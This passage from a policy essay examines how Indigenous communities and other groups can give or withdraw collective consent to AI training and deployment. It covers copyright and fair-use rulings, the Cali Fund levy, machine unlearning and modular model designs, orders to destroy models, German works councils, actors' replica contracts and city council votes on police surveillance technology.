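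Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting opt-outs, and to publish a summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's template for the summary, a large developer lists the tenth of scraped websites from which it took the most data. A small Māori radio station's website would probably not be listed, so its staff could not tell from the summary whether the developer had copied their programmes.

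Under free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), silence counts as a refusal, whereas under an opt-out it counts as permission. An opt-out suits large publishers better than small communities. A newspaper can change one setting on its own website, while a tribe whose elders appear on forty websites may have to persuade the owner of each one to do the same.

The United States has no opt-out law for training. A developer sued for copying can plead fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Whether it applies depends partly on the purpose of the copying and on whether the copying harms the market for the original. Williams (2026) reviewed the cases in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* and found that, as of November 2026, courts had not settled whether fair use covers AI training.

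In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that AI companies' training was fair use. William Alsup held that developers may train on books they have bought lawfully (JURIST, *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic*, 2026). Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had argued their case badly, but wrote that training on copyrighted work without permission would often be illegal.

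On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the first federal appeals court to rule on AI training, held that ROSS Intelligence had infringed copyright by using summaries from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a rival search tool. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court for giving the summaries any copyright protection. The judges stressed that the case was not about generative AI, but lawyers expect both sides in generative AI cases to test the ruling's reasoning soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

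The largest payment so far came from a settlement over how Anthropic obtained books. It had downloaded pirated copies, and in July 2026 a judge approved its agreement to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book (Fortune, 2026). By then, owners had filed claims for 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible works (Writer Beware, *Anthropic Settlement Update*, 2026). The Authors Guild notes that owners of other works can still sue because they gave up no legal claims.

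### Why copyright protects owners and not communities

The Anthropic settlement covers only works that have one of two standard book-trade numbers and were registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication and before Anthropic downloaded them, according to the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). An elder's recorded stories would not qualify. A printed collection of them might, but the money would go to the copyright owner, which could be an anthropologist's publisher.

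This follows from the purpose of copyright, which is to give control over a particular work to the person who made it or to whoever bought the rights. The 1994 interview probably belongs to the radio station, which can license it to a developer over the objections of the speaker's whole tribe, or opt out when the tribe would prefer to take part. Nobody owns te reo Māori itself, so a developer that trains a model to use the language from a thousand licensed recordings does not infringe copyright, however many speakers object.

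Copyright also gives communities little protection from harms that do not affect sales. In deciding whether copying is fair use, a court considers whether it damages the market for the work. A model that mispronounces tribal names or helps the police search telephone calls does not reduce sales of the recordings that the developer copied, so an Indigenous people could suffer serious harm from it and still lose a copyright case.

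Collecting societies, which license music and texts for thousands of authors, come closest to exercising a collective right. In November 2025 GEMA, the German society for composers and songwriters, won a ruling in Munich against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had memorised. GEMA can act because each member has signed over rights to it. A community could do the same by asking speakers to assign their recordings to a common body, much as Te Hiku holds recordings under its licence. The body would have no power over speakers who had not joined or over recordings that outsiders owned.

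### How data differ from land

The Māori ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru compares data to "our land and natural resources" (New Straits Times, 2023). The comparison explains why people who have lost land object so strongly when companies take recordings. But a developer could use its weaknesses to argue against requiring consent.

An AI developer can usually do without any one collection of data, whereas a mining company needs the hill that contains the ore. Māori audio made up about 0.2 per cent of Whisper's training hours, and few people who do not speak Māori would have noticed if it had been left out. This weakens the community's bargaining position, because a developer that dislikes its terms can leave the data out. It also removes the best argument for overriding a refusal, which is that millions of people need the project.

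A developer that wants to sell a Māori speech product needs Māori speech data. The Māori community can then bargain over access as a landowner would, but only if the developer cannot take the same speech from the web for free.

Communities mostly fear what somebody will do with a copy of a recording, such as imitating an elder's voice. A developer could say that it has taken nothing, because copying leaves the original intact, whereas Rio Tinto's explosives destroyed the shelters at Juukan Gorge. But once a public model can repeat restricted ceremonial knowledge, nobody can make that knowledge secret again. A tribe that hoped to earn money from its own speech recogniser will also struggle if a large company offers a free one trained on the same voices.

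The objection still has some force for harmless uses. If a developer used recordings of Māori radio only to teach software to tell speech from music, it would be hard to name anyone who was worse off. Telling the community and giving it a chance to object would probably be enough.

Tracing the sources of a training set is a more practical difficulty. An anthropologist might have published a Māori story in 1900, an encyclopedia might have summarised it in English, and a thousand websites might have copied the summary. No developer could obey a rule that required it to find every such passage and ask about it. Whole recordings and archives are much easier to trace. A developer can keep the web address of every file, sort the files by language and check them against a register of protected collections. A developer that discards those records should not be able to claim later that it didn't know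 where its data came from. The Anthropic settlement suggests that whether developers trace owners depends partly on incentives, although most recordings lack the catalogue numbers that books have.

A developer also cannot list in advance every use of a general model, so consent to "AI training" would resemble the broad form the Havasupai participants signed. A community could instead agree to named uses, such as captions and dictation, rule out others, such as voice imitation, and require the developer to ask again about anything else. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech AI, recommends licences that let communities veto high-stakes commercial applications.

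A developer that plans to release the model for download should tell the community that the developer will not be able to enforce limits on how others use it. Some communities would reasonably refuse, or agree only to a narrow model that does little besides transcribe speech.

A community that refuses to let its data be used can end up with worse AI services. Of the differences between land and data, this one should worry defenders of consent most. Those who lose may be deaf members who need captions or older members who are uncomfortable in English, and they may not be the ones who made the decision. This is a good reason for a community to say yes, but it does not excuse a developer from asking, because the community's members know better than the developer how much they need the tool and what they fear from it.

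Some communities may not regard exclusion as a loss. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) uses the term "productive non-recognition" for cases in which people do not want software to recognise or record certain speech because of privacy, cultural protocol or resistance to surveillance. For example, a community that distrusts the police may prefer that software cannot understand its telephone calls.

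A community that refuses a company's request can also sometimes build its own tool. Te Hiku built its own speech recogniser, but it had decades of recordings and seven years of government research funding. Most small language communities have neither, so they may have to choose between a large company's tool on the company's terms and no tool, which is not a very free choice. Public money for community-run tools would do more to make their consent voluntary than a better consent form.

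### Permission for each plant

Governments have already tried to regulate genetic resources, which people once collected in one place and anyone can now download as data. For much of the twentieth century, a researcher could take a medicinal plant from a community's land, and a company could patent a drug made from it without paying the community. The Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 treaty under the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, was meant to end this by requiring permission case by case.

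A cosmetics company that wants to study a root from another country, for example, needs prior informed consent from that country's government, unless the country has waived the requirement. The company must also agree terms, including how it will share any benefits, such as royalties, training or joint research. If an Indigenous or local community has an established right over the plant, or knows how to use it, the government must take steps to ensure that the community has agreed as well. But the treaty leaves these steps to each country's own law, and a government that does not recognise a community's rights can give that community very little say.

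The treaty also requires countries to set up checkpoints, such as a research funder or a patent office, where users of genetic resources have to show that they had permission. AI has no equivalent, but a public funder could require proof of consent before paying for a speech model, and a site that hosts datasets could require it before accepting one.

Case-by-case permission to use a plant works only if somebody has to go and collect it. Scientists can now read an organism's genetic code and store it as digital sequence information, which others can download (John and Chandrashekar, 2026, *Why digital genetic data debate matters to India's farmers and researchers*). A cosmetics company no longer needs to visit the country where the plant grows or ask anyone there. It may compare one sequence with millions of others worldwide, and nobody can say how much each contributed to the final product.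 An AI developer with a dataset scraped from the web is in much the same position.

### The Cali Fund

In November 2024, at the COP16 biodiversity conference in Cali, Colombia, governments replaced individual deals over genetic sequence data with a common fund. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), a company that benefits commercially from this data, directly or indirectly, should pay the Cali Fund 1 per cent of its profits or 0.1 per cent of its revenue each year. These rates are indicative and apply to companies that exceed at least two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The listed sectors include drugs, cosmetics, plant breeding and AI services that use genetic sequences. Public databases and universities do not have to pay.

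At least half the money should support Indigenous peoples and local communities, where national law and circumstances allow, through governments or through institutions that the communities choose.

A company with revenue of $10 billion and profits of $500 million would pay $5 million under a levy of 1% of profits, or $10 million under a levy of 0.1% of revenue. An AI developer with the same revenue and no profits would owe nothing under the first levy and $10 million under the second. A levy on AI training would therefore have to be based on revenue, or many developers could avoid it by making losses.

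The Cali Fund's designers mentioned raising $1 billion a year. By the end of 2025 it had received $1,000 from one company, TierraViva AI, and had $997 left after interest and fees, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *The Cali Fund Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026). By 20 October 2026 it had received a total of $7,085 from three companies, and two others had pledged $3,571, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The communities' half of the $7,085 would be about $3,540, shared worldwide.

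The main reason is that companies do not have to pay. The decision only invites governments to encourage contributions, and one policy adviser told AFP that no country had passed or was discussing a law to do so. A company that pays when its competitors don't only raises its own costs. Companies also want to know how the fund will spend their money, and whether national authorities will accept its certificates or charge them again. The drug industry's international federation says the fund overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how its members use genetic data.

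At the COP17 conference in Yerevan, Armenia, which ended on 31 October 2026, the presidency asked ministers whether companies' payments should be based on all their revenue or only on revenue from products that use genetic data (COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*). A levy on AI would raise the same question, since a company such as Google earns money from many products that contain some AI.

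Chandrasekhar, Dunne and colleagues (2026) report in *COP17* that countries approved all the major texts in Yerevan. The president's draft decision on *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* kept the indicative rates. It allowed the fund to pay out money before the next conference, in 2028, only if the fund first reached $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had received.

### Whether a levy can replace consent

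The decision on the Cali Fund does not formally change consent requirements. It leaves national rules on access to genetic resources in place and covers only data that are already public and carry no conflicting terms. But once a sequence is in a public database, the community it came from cannot refuse a particular use. A company that pays into the fund receives a certificate and cannot be expected to share more money under the scheme that year, and it never has to consult the community.

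The fund is therefore compensation for the absence of consent. The CBD Alliance, a network of civil society groups, warned in its *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026) that the scheme must not become another way to commercialise genetic resources without prior informed consent.

Compensation is reasonable when only money is at stake. If a company has learned a little from each of ten million web pages, asking every author would cost more than the use is worth. A levy could instead return some of the value to the communities whose languages and knowledge contributed to it, for example by funding archives, language teaching and community-run speech tools. A levy can also cover untraceable material, which a consent rule can't.

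Payment does not resolve objections that are not about money. The Havasupai sued over research into their ancestors' migration, but not to get royalties from it. A tribe that forbids outsiders to hear a ceremonial song does not permit it by receiving a share of a company's revenue. An AI levy should therefore apply to mixed and untraceable data, and communities should keep the right to refuse the use of identifiable collections. The levy's certificates should record only payment, so that a developer cannot present one as permission to copy an archive that has refused. A community should also be able to accept its share without giving up its right to refuse later uses.

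A levy also has to be compulsory. South Africa requires companies that commercialise native plants to have a permit and a benefit-sharing agreement. In 2019, after years of negotiation, its rooibos tea industry agreed to pay Khoi and San communities, who had used the plant long before the industry existed, 1.5 per cent of the price farmers receive. The first payment, in 2022, was about 12 million rand (roughly $700,000), about a hundred times what the Cali Fund has collected worldwide.

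## Withdrawing consent after a model has been trained

Under the UN guidance on free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), a people can withdraw its consent or attach conditions to it. An archive can honour a withdrawal by deleting files, but this does not change a model already trained on them. A developer can reliably remove what the model learned only by retraining it without the data, or by having designed it so that parts of it can be removed. Neither method changes copies of the model that other people have downloaded.

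### The Algonquian dictionaries

The Algonquian Dictionaries Project runs online dictionaries with Indigenous language groups in Canada. A computer science professor wanted to build machine translation for one of the languages, but the Indigenous scholars and organisations the professor approached were not interested. In March 2023 the professor's students asked the dictionary's editors for its full data, and the editors told them to get the language group's permission. The team still copied all the trilingual example sentences, which the public could not download as a set.

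That October the team presented its results at a conference and described the work as a collaboration with the Indigenous group. One of the dictionary's editors was in the audience. The Indigenous organisations and the four editors then demanded that the researchers delete the data from every repository, corpus and backup, and stop calling the project a collaboration.

Azin and colleagues cite this demand as an example of data principles protecting Indigenous knowledge in practice. It is a modest example, because the letter came after the experiments and gave the editors no way to inspect the team's computers. Deleting the sentences would not change a translation model already trained on them. The group had never consented, but a community that withdrew its consent would face the same difficulties.

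The copying also affected a team of European linguists who had asked properly and negotiated a restrictive agreement to use data from the same project. Because of the copying, the Indigenous group declined to go ahead, and the linguists left the Algonquian languages out of their study.

### Seven ways to honour a withdrawal

A developer can respond to a withdrawal in several ways, listed here from weakest to strongest.

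| Response | What the developer does | Cost | How to check | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop collecting | Tells its crawler to skip the community's websites | Almost nothing | The websites' logs show visits by known crawlers | Everything already copied |
| Delete from the dataset | Erases the files and their backups | Low, if it recorded where each file came from | An auditor searches the stored data | Models already trained |
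| Exclude from the next model | Filters the data out before training | Possibly worse results in that language or subject | An auditor checks the list of training files | Older models, and copies on other websites |
| Block outputs | Adds a filter that refuses certain requests | Low, but it also refuses some harmless requests | Anyone can try to get past the filter | The knowledge inside the model |
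| Approximate unlearning | Adjusts the finished model to weaken what it learned | Much less than retraining, but related knowledge may suffer | Specialists test the model's answers and internal states | Often, traces that can return |
| Retrain | Trains again without the data | Up to the full cost of training | An auditor checks the training records | Other people's copies |
| Destroy the model | Deletes the model and its backups | The whole value of the model | An inspection or sworn statement | Other people's copies, and anything made with the model |

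Blocking outputs with a filter is the quickest way to stop a specific harm, such as imitation of an elder's voice. It works while the model runs on the developer's servers, but someone who downloads the model can usually remove the filter.

Most of the other checks depend on the developer's records, so a community would need a contract that gives an independent auditor access to them. An archive could also add a few invented sentences to its online copy and later test whether a model can complete them. Success would suggest that the model was trained on the archive, though a model could fail the test and still have been trained on it.

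### Leaving data out of the next model

Developers replace commercial models often, so excluding a community's data from the next model could end most uses of that data fairly soon, as long as the developer retires the old model and trains the new one from scratch. But developers often continue training an older model instead, and the new version then retains what the old one learned.

A withdrawal can also apply to data that a developer copied years ago. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open Swiss language model whose developers looked up which websites now block AI crawlers, then removed those sites' pages from older collections before training.

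Honouring such refusals may reduce a model's performance less than developers fear. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the 8 per cent of training text that came from websites that had opted out. Scores on general knowledge hardly changed, but scores on medical knowledge fell because major medical publishers had opted out. Performance in a small language might fall further, since one archive can hold most of the language's recordings.

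Excluding a website can also leave much of its content in the training data. After Fan and colleagues filtered out the *New York Times* website, the share of documents containing a long passage that matched its articles fell only from 0.354 to 0.267 per cent. Many of the remaining passages came from other sites that had republished the articles. Retold stories, which a developer can rarely trace, would also remain.

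In October 2026, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material on cyberattacks from its training amid fears of AI-powered attacks (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). The released version solved 81 per cent of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained with the material and 33.3 per cent for the earlier Kimi K3, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

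Removing the material lowered the model's hacking ability by about a tenth, but it remained far above the previous model's. This is unsurprising, because hacking relies on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Similarly, a model trained without a people's recordings of a ceremony might still describe the ceremony from travel books. Excluding data should work better for a rare language, since a model learns very little of its vocabulary from English text.

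Developers can filter more widely to catch more of a subject, but they also lose more material that nobody objected to. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), for example, compares removing only biology articles with also removing articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which often contain biology. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful documents, so filtering out whole documents loses useful text too. A community that withdraws consent would therefore have to say whether it means its own archive, every quotation from it, or everything written about its culture.

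### Approximate unlearning

Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. A common approximate method roughly reverses training by adjusting the model's numerical parameters so that it is less likely to produce the passages being removed. The method also trains the model on other text to limit the damage to the rest of the model.

Approximate unlearning takes much less computation than retraining, but it often hides knowledge without removing it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) found that a model may stop giving an answer while its internal states still contain the information, and that a little further training can bring the answer back. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) found traces of deleted data in models that had passed the usual tests, but almost none in a model retrained without the data. In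 *SoK*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 works and ran their own experiments on text and images, and found that forgetting was again often shallow.

Unlearning can also remove too much. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) used two common methods to remove single Wikipedia articles from a model, and the model lost facts from related articles at about the same rate as facts from the targeted ones. A developer that tried to remove one family's stories might therefore damage what the model had learned from the stories of neighbouring families who wanted theirs kept.

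These results support using approximate unlearning until the next model is ready, but the fact that a model no longer repeats a story does not show that its developer has honoured a withdrawal. Leaving the data out before training is considerably more durable, according to *DETER* (2026), although a model can still learn something about the excluded subject from the remaining data.

### Exact unlearning

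Exact unlearning produces a model that could have come from training without the withdrawn data. The obvious method is to retrain from scratch without that data, but *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls even partial retraining prohibitively expensive for models with billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Gupta, Lanteigne and Kingsley warned in *SECure* (2020) that developers had no clear way to honour withdrawn consent without retraining.

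*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to remove data without retraining the whole system. The developer splits the data into separate groups, called shards, trains one model on each, and combines their outputs by vote. Each recording affects only the model trained on its shard, so if someone withdraws a recording, the developer only has to retrain that model.

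*Teaching Machines to Unlearn* (Choquette-Choo, Chandrasekaran and Papernot, 2020) gives an example with 1,000,000 items split into ten shards of 100,000. Deleting one item means retraining only that shard's model, on the remaining 99,999 items. Without shards, the developer would have to retrain on 999,999 items, so the method cuts retraining by about 90 per cent.

A community is likely to withdraw many recordings at once, which can destroy this advantage. If the recordings are scattered at random over ten shards, the chance that a given shard contains none of *n* withdrawn recordings is 0.9ⁿ, so the developer must on average redo a share of 1 − 0.9ⁿ of the training.

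| Recordings withdrawn | Training redone if they are scattered | Training redone if they share one shard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 10% |
| 50 | more than 99% | 10% |

A developer that expects a community might withdraw should therefore keep that community's data together, and Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping data by how likely it is to be deleted. But if all the Māori recordings are in one shard, nine of the ten models will not have been trained on any Māori, and they can outvote the one that has. Choquette-Choo and colleagues similarly caution that the people most likely to request deletion may be marginalised, and that the system must still work well for them.

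The developer can save more work by dividing each shard into slices, adding one slice at a time and saving a copy of the model before each addition. To remove a recording, the developer resumes training from the last copy saved before that recording was added. This requires more storage but does not reduce accuracy.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested the method with 20 shards of 50 slices each. On two simple tasks, it was 4.63 and 2.45 times as fast as full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On a harder image-recognition task, it was only 1.36 times as fast and lost about 19 points. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced that loss to about two points. Sharding stopped saving time once the number of deletion requests reached about three times the number of shards. It must also be set up before training, so it cannot help a community whose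 data are already in a model trained without it.

### Models designed for removal

Newer designs let a developer remove data without retraining. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) combined a public model with modules for news, mathematics, computer code and other subjects. Each data owner can train a module on its own computers and share it without sharing the data. When the researchers switched off the news module, the model became worse at writing news but did about as well on other tasks.

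Under this design, a Māori broadcaster could contribute a module for two years and withdraw it when the licence ends, but it would have to trust the developer to delete its copy. The module might also reveal some of its training data. Shi and colleagues tested a set of mathematics documents and recovered 0.7 per cent of them from the combined model, a rate that would be too high for restricted ceremonial knowledge. They recommend extra privacy protection for sensitive data. Scale is another obstacle, because each module was trained on 50 billion tokens (words or parts of words), far more text than most small languages have.

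Ghosal and colleagues divided a model more finely. During training, every source uses a shared set of artificial neurons plus a small selection assigned to that source. Facts found only in one source tend to collect in its assigned neurons, which the developer can later switch off. In a model trained on about six million Wikipedia articles, switching off an article's neurons removed the facts unique to that article and kept those that other articles also contained. The results closely matched those of retraining without the article.

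This method is impressive, but it would not remove a story that ten websites had retold, because the model would have learned the story from all of them. The developer must also label every source before training. The method still needs testing at commercial scale, since the model had one billion parameters and Kimi K3 has nearly three trillion. Even so, developers can no longer say that removal is impossible in principle. A developer that promises a community the right to withdraw should have to explain how its model's design makes that possible.

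### Orders to destroy models

Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models as well as data. Everalbum, an American photo-storage company, used customers' photos to develop facial recognition. It also kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. A 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, required the company to delete those photos and the models it had developed from customers' photos. In 2022 the commission required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built with data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

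In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said those regulators could order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed personal data if erasure was proportionate.

These orders take away what a company gained by breaking the law. If Everalbum had deleted only the photos, it would have kept the technology it built with them. Destroying the model also avoids any argument over whether traces of the data remain in it.

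But the American orders protected individual consumers from companies that had deceived them or broken the law. A community that gave valid consent and later changed its mind would have a weaker claim. If one archive withdrew its consent, destroying a model that millions of people use would also be excessive. Destruction is more reasonable when a model, such as a synthetic voice built from an elder's recordings, depends mainly on one community's data.

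### Copies that nobody can recall

Everalbum could delete its models because it controlled them. Meta, however, published text-to-speech models for four Indigenous languages in Canada. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* (Pine, 2026), written with the First Peoples' Cultural Council and the Endangered Languages Project, reports that Meta trained them on scraped recordings, apparently against the data provider's terms. The speakers had not given permission and did not know about the release. Meta could take the models down, but people who had already downloaded them could still use them to generate speech.

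Datasets spread in a similar way. A researcher might transcribe a community's recordings, translate the transcripts and publish the translations as a new collection. Deleting the original audio would leave the translations online, perhaps without any mention of the community. A developer could keep a list of the people it gave data to and tell them when a community withdraws consent, but probably only honest users would comply.

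Models trained on another model's outputs, a practice called distillation, are the hardest copies to trace. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a US official accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. It suggests that K3 was weak at hacking because Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so the outputs contained little about hacking. If so, a distilled model partly inherits both the content and the gaps of the first model's outputs. A people's stories could therefore pass to a second model whose developer never held a recording and would have no file to delete.

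### If a withdrawal cannot be honoured

One option is to require the developer to explain the permanent effects before training starts, as a surgeon does before an operation, and to say which of the seven responses it can carry out. Publishing a model for download should require a separate decision. Pine and the two organisations ask for continued consent before anyone distributes models, training data or synthetic speech. A community could try the model on servers it controls and hear the results before deciding about publication.

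Time-limited licences would help with models that stay on a developer's servers. A licence could cover one named model for two years, after which the developer would have to renew it, remove the data's influence or retire the model. A fixed term would also answer much of developers' reasonable objection that nobody will invest in a model that a community could shut down at any time. The licence would need to cover the model as well as the recordings, because otherwise the developer could return the recordings when the licence expired and keep using the model trained on them.

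Payment is the weakest remedy, though it is better than nothing. A developer that cannot remove withdrawn data could pay the community for as long as it uses the model, separately from any general benefit-sharing fund. If the fee rose each year, the developer would have a reason to retire the model or build the next one so that withdrawn data can be removed. A low fee would make it cheap to ignore the withdrawal. A developer that cannot guarantee removal should not train on knowledge that a people never wanted outsiders to learn.

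## Collective consent to the use of AI at work, in cities and in public services

When a group refuses the use of an AI system, the employer or city that runs it can switch it off without having to remove what the model has learned. Some groups without Indigenous status already have a legal say in such decisions. German employees can hold up monitoring software, American actors can refuse the use of digital copies of themselves, and councils in some US cities must vote before the police acquire surveillance technology. All of these powers have limits and leave out some of the people the technology affects.

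### Works councils in Germany

Staff in German workplaces with at least five employees can elect a works council. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination, which means that the employer needs its agreement on certain matters, including the use of technology to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this rule to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so it covers most software that records what identifiable employees do.

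Suppose a private hospital wants scheduling software that logs how long each nurse spends with a patient. The hospital must tell the works council about the plan in good time and explain what the software records. The council can bring in an expert at the hospital's expense, and since 2021 the law has presumed that the council needs one to assess AI. The two sides then negotiate an agreement, which might let the software plan shifts but forbid managers to use the logs in disciplinary cases. If the hospital switches the software on without an agreement, the council can ask a labour court to stop it.

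If the talks fail, either side can go to a conciliation board. The hospital and the council appoint equal numbers of members, and a neutral chair breaks any tie. The board's decision replaces the agreement, so the board can impose the software on nurses who object or set stricter limits than the hospital wanted. The works council can stop the hospital from acting alone, but it cannot permanently block the software. A conciliation board has less of a stake in the result than a government, which usually holds the power to override under mining law and may want the project itself.

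Because the right depends on monitoring, it does not cover every use of AI. Rödl & Partner's *AI systems in the employment relationship* describes a medical technology company that wanted to let its staff use ChatGPT through a web browser. In December 2023 the works council demanded that the company prohibit AI tools until the two sides agreed on rules, according to the law firm FGvW. The Hamburg Labour Court ruled against the council on 16 January 2024.

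According to Littler's *Germany*, the staff used private ChatGPT accounts, which the company could not monitor. The browser did record visits to the site, and the works council had a right to decide about that recording. But the court held that employees' representatives had already exercised this right through a group-wide agreement on browsers, according to SKW Schwarz. The court also treated the company's ChatGPT guidelines as instructions about how to do the work, which an employer can give without the works council's agreement.

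The ruling came from one local court, and Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024) noted that there was still little case law. The reasoning would probably not help a company that provides its own accounts and can read the logs. But the monitoring rule gives a works council no power to refuse an AI tool that lets a company halve a department, as long as the tool does not record what anyone does. The company would have to inform and consult the council and, for large job cuts, negotiate compensation. Most small German companies have no works council.

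### Actors and their digital replicas

SAG-AFTRA, the union of American screen actors, has negotiated consent terms for digital replicas, computer-generated copies of a particular performer's voice or likeness. Under the contract that followed the union's 2023 strike, a producer owns a replica made during a job but cannot use it without the performer's consent and, in most cases, further payment, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024). The producer proposes the replica and must explain its intended use, and the performer decides whether to agree.

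SAG-AFTRA acknowledges in *A.I. Consent* (2024) that a producer may decline to hire a performer who refuses to be scanned. The union argues that members at least learn of the scan beforehand and no longer face demands on set. For advertisements, a 2025 contract requires 48 hours' notice in most cases, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Such notice helps a well-known actor with other offers much more than it helps someone who needs the job to pay the rent, who can give informed consent but is not very free to refuse.

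The union has responded with limits on producers in its 2026 film and television contract. Producers must have an "articulable business reason" to scan anyone, and they may not use a performer's replica to replace that performer during a strike, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. Without the strike rule, studios could keep filming with replicas of striking performers, and the union would lose much of its bargaining power. More than 91 per cent of voting members approved the contract, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*.

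Union members consent to the minimum terms by vote, and each performer then decides about her own replica within those terms. Because the union does not decide whether a particular actor may license her face, this avoids some of the conflict that arises when an elder wants to share her voice and her community objects. It works because a face belongs to one person, unlike a language or a ceremonial song.

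Some AI performers are not copies of anyone, so there is no individual to ask for consent. The 2026 contract deals with these "synthetic performers" collectively. In it, producers state that they do not intend to use one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film, compared with both a human actor and a replica of one. If the two sides cannot agree, the union has no veto, but it can ask an arbitrator for damages, which may exceed what a human actor would have earned. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* points out that the contract does not define "significant additional value", so the first arbitrators will largely decide how strong the rule is.

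The contracts have also moved towards requiring consent for training. In its advice on the 2023 terms, SAG-AFTRA left the question open until the courts and the copyright office had dealt with it. According to SAG-AFTRA, the 2025 advertising contract prohibits companies from training AI on performers' data without consent. Like Te Hiku Media's licence, the contract binds only those who have agreed to it.

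### Public votes on police surveillance

American police departments used to buy surveillance technology much as they bought cars, without a public vote. In 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union began campaigning for local laws to change this, and 25 places had passed some version by 2021. San Diego's ordinance, described by Wray (2022), in *San Diego’s surveillance tech ordinance receives approval*, is typical of the stronger ones:

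1. The police, or another city department, propose a technology and hold community meetings where they want to use it.
2. They publish a report on its likely impact and a policy on how they will use it.
3. A privacy advisory board of residents reviews both documents.
4. The city council decides whether to approve the technology.
5. The city reviews each approved technology every year.

A law's wording can determine which side a deadlock favours. Under the American Civil Liberties Union's model law, police must stop using an existing technology if the council has not approved it within 180 days of receiving the documents. Silence counts as refusal, as it does under free, prior and informed consent (FPIC).

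*Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing* (Fidler, 2020) examined how such laws worked in practice. All but New York's gave the council or another body power to approve or reject new technology. New York's council could only demand reports. Seven of the fourteen places were actively overseeing their police and four were not. Two laws were too recent to judge, and public documents did not show whether Nashville had put its law into effect.

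Santa Clara County, Oakland and Davis had all required police to revise their policies on using a technology. The study mentions no outright refusal by any council, so conditions seem to have been more common than refusals. The lack of refusals might mean the votes were a formality, but police may also have avoided making requests they expected councils to reject.

Later votes on Flock Safety were more contentious. The company's cameras photograph passing cars, and its software reads the number plates and lets police look up where a car has been.

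| City | Date | Council's decision |
|---|---|---|
| San Diego | December 2025 | Kept streetlight cameras, 6–2, and plate readers, 5–3 |
| Oakland | December 2025 | Approved a network of nearly 300 cameras, 7–1 |
| Santa Cruz | January 2026 | Ended its contract, 6–1 |
| Mountain View | Early 2026 | Ended its contract unanimously |
| San Jose | March 2026 | Kept the cameras but restricted their use, unanimously |
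| San Diego | June 2026 | Continued its contract |
| San Diego | November 2026 | Ended its use of Flock, 7–0 |

These votes made the news because people fought over them, so they are weak evidence about the average request. In December 2025 San Diego's council approved all 54 police technologies before it, 52 of them unanimously, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025). Most of the hundreds of residents who spoke were opposed. The month before, the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) had found that both the police and Flock were breaking the ordinance. It advised the council to stop using plate readers until the police changed their surveillance report, but the council did not have to follow this advice.

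Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the San Diego police had quietly signed another contract with Flock. An opponent told the news site that the city had used a "technical loophole" to do so while hundreds of residents were objecting at City Hall. *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a news report reposted by the local refugee organisation PANA, calls the November vote a "stunning turnaround" from five months earlier. Public opposition also ended a streetlight camera project on which the city had agreed to spend $30 million about a decade ago, according to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026).

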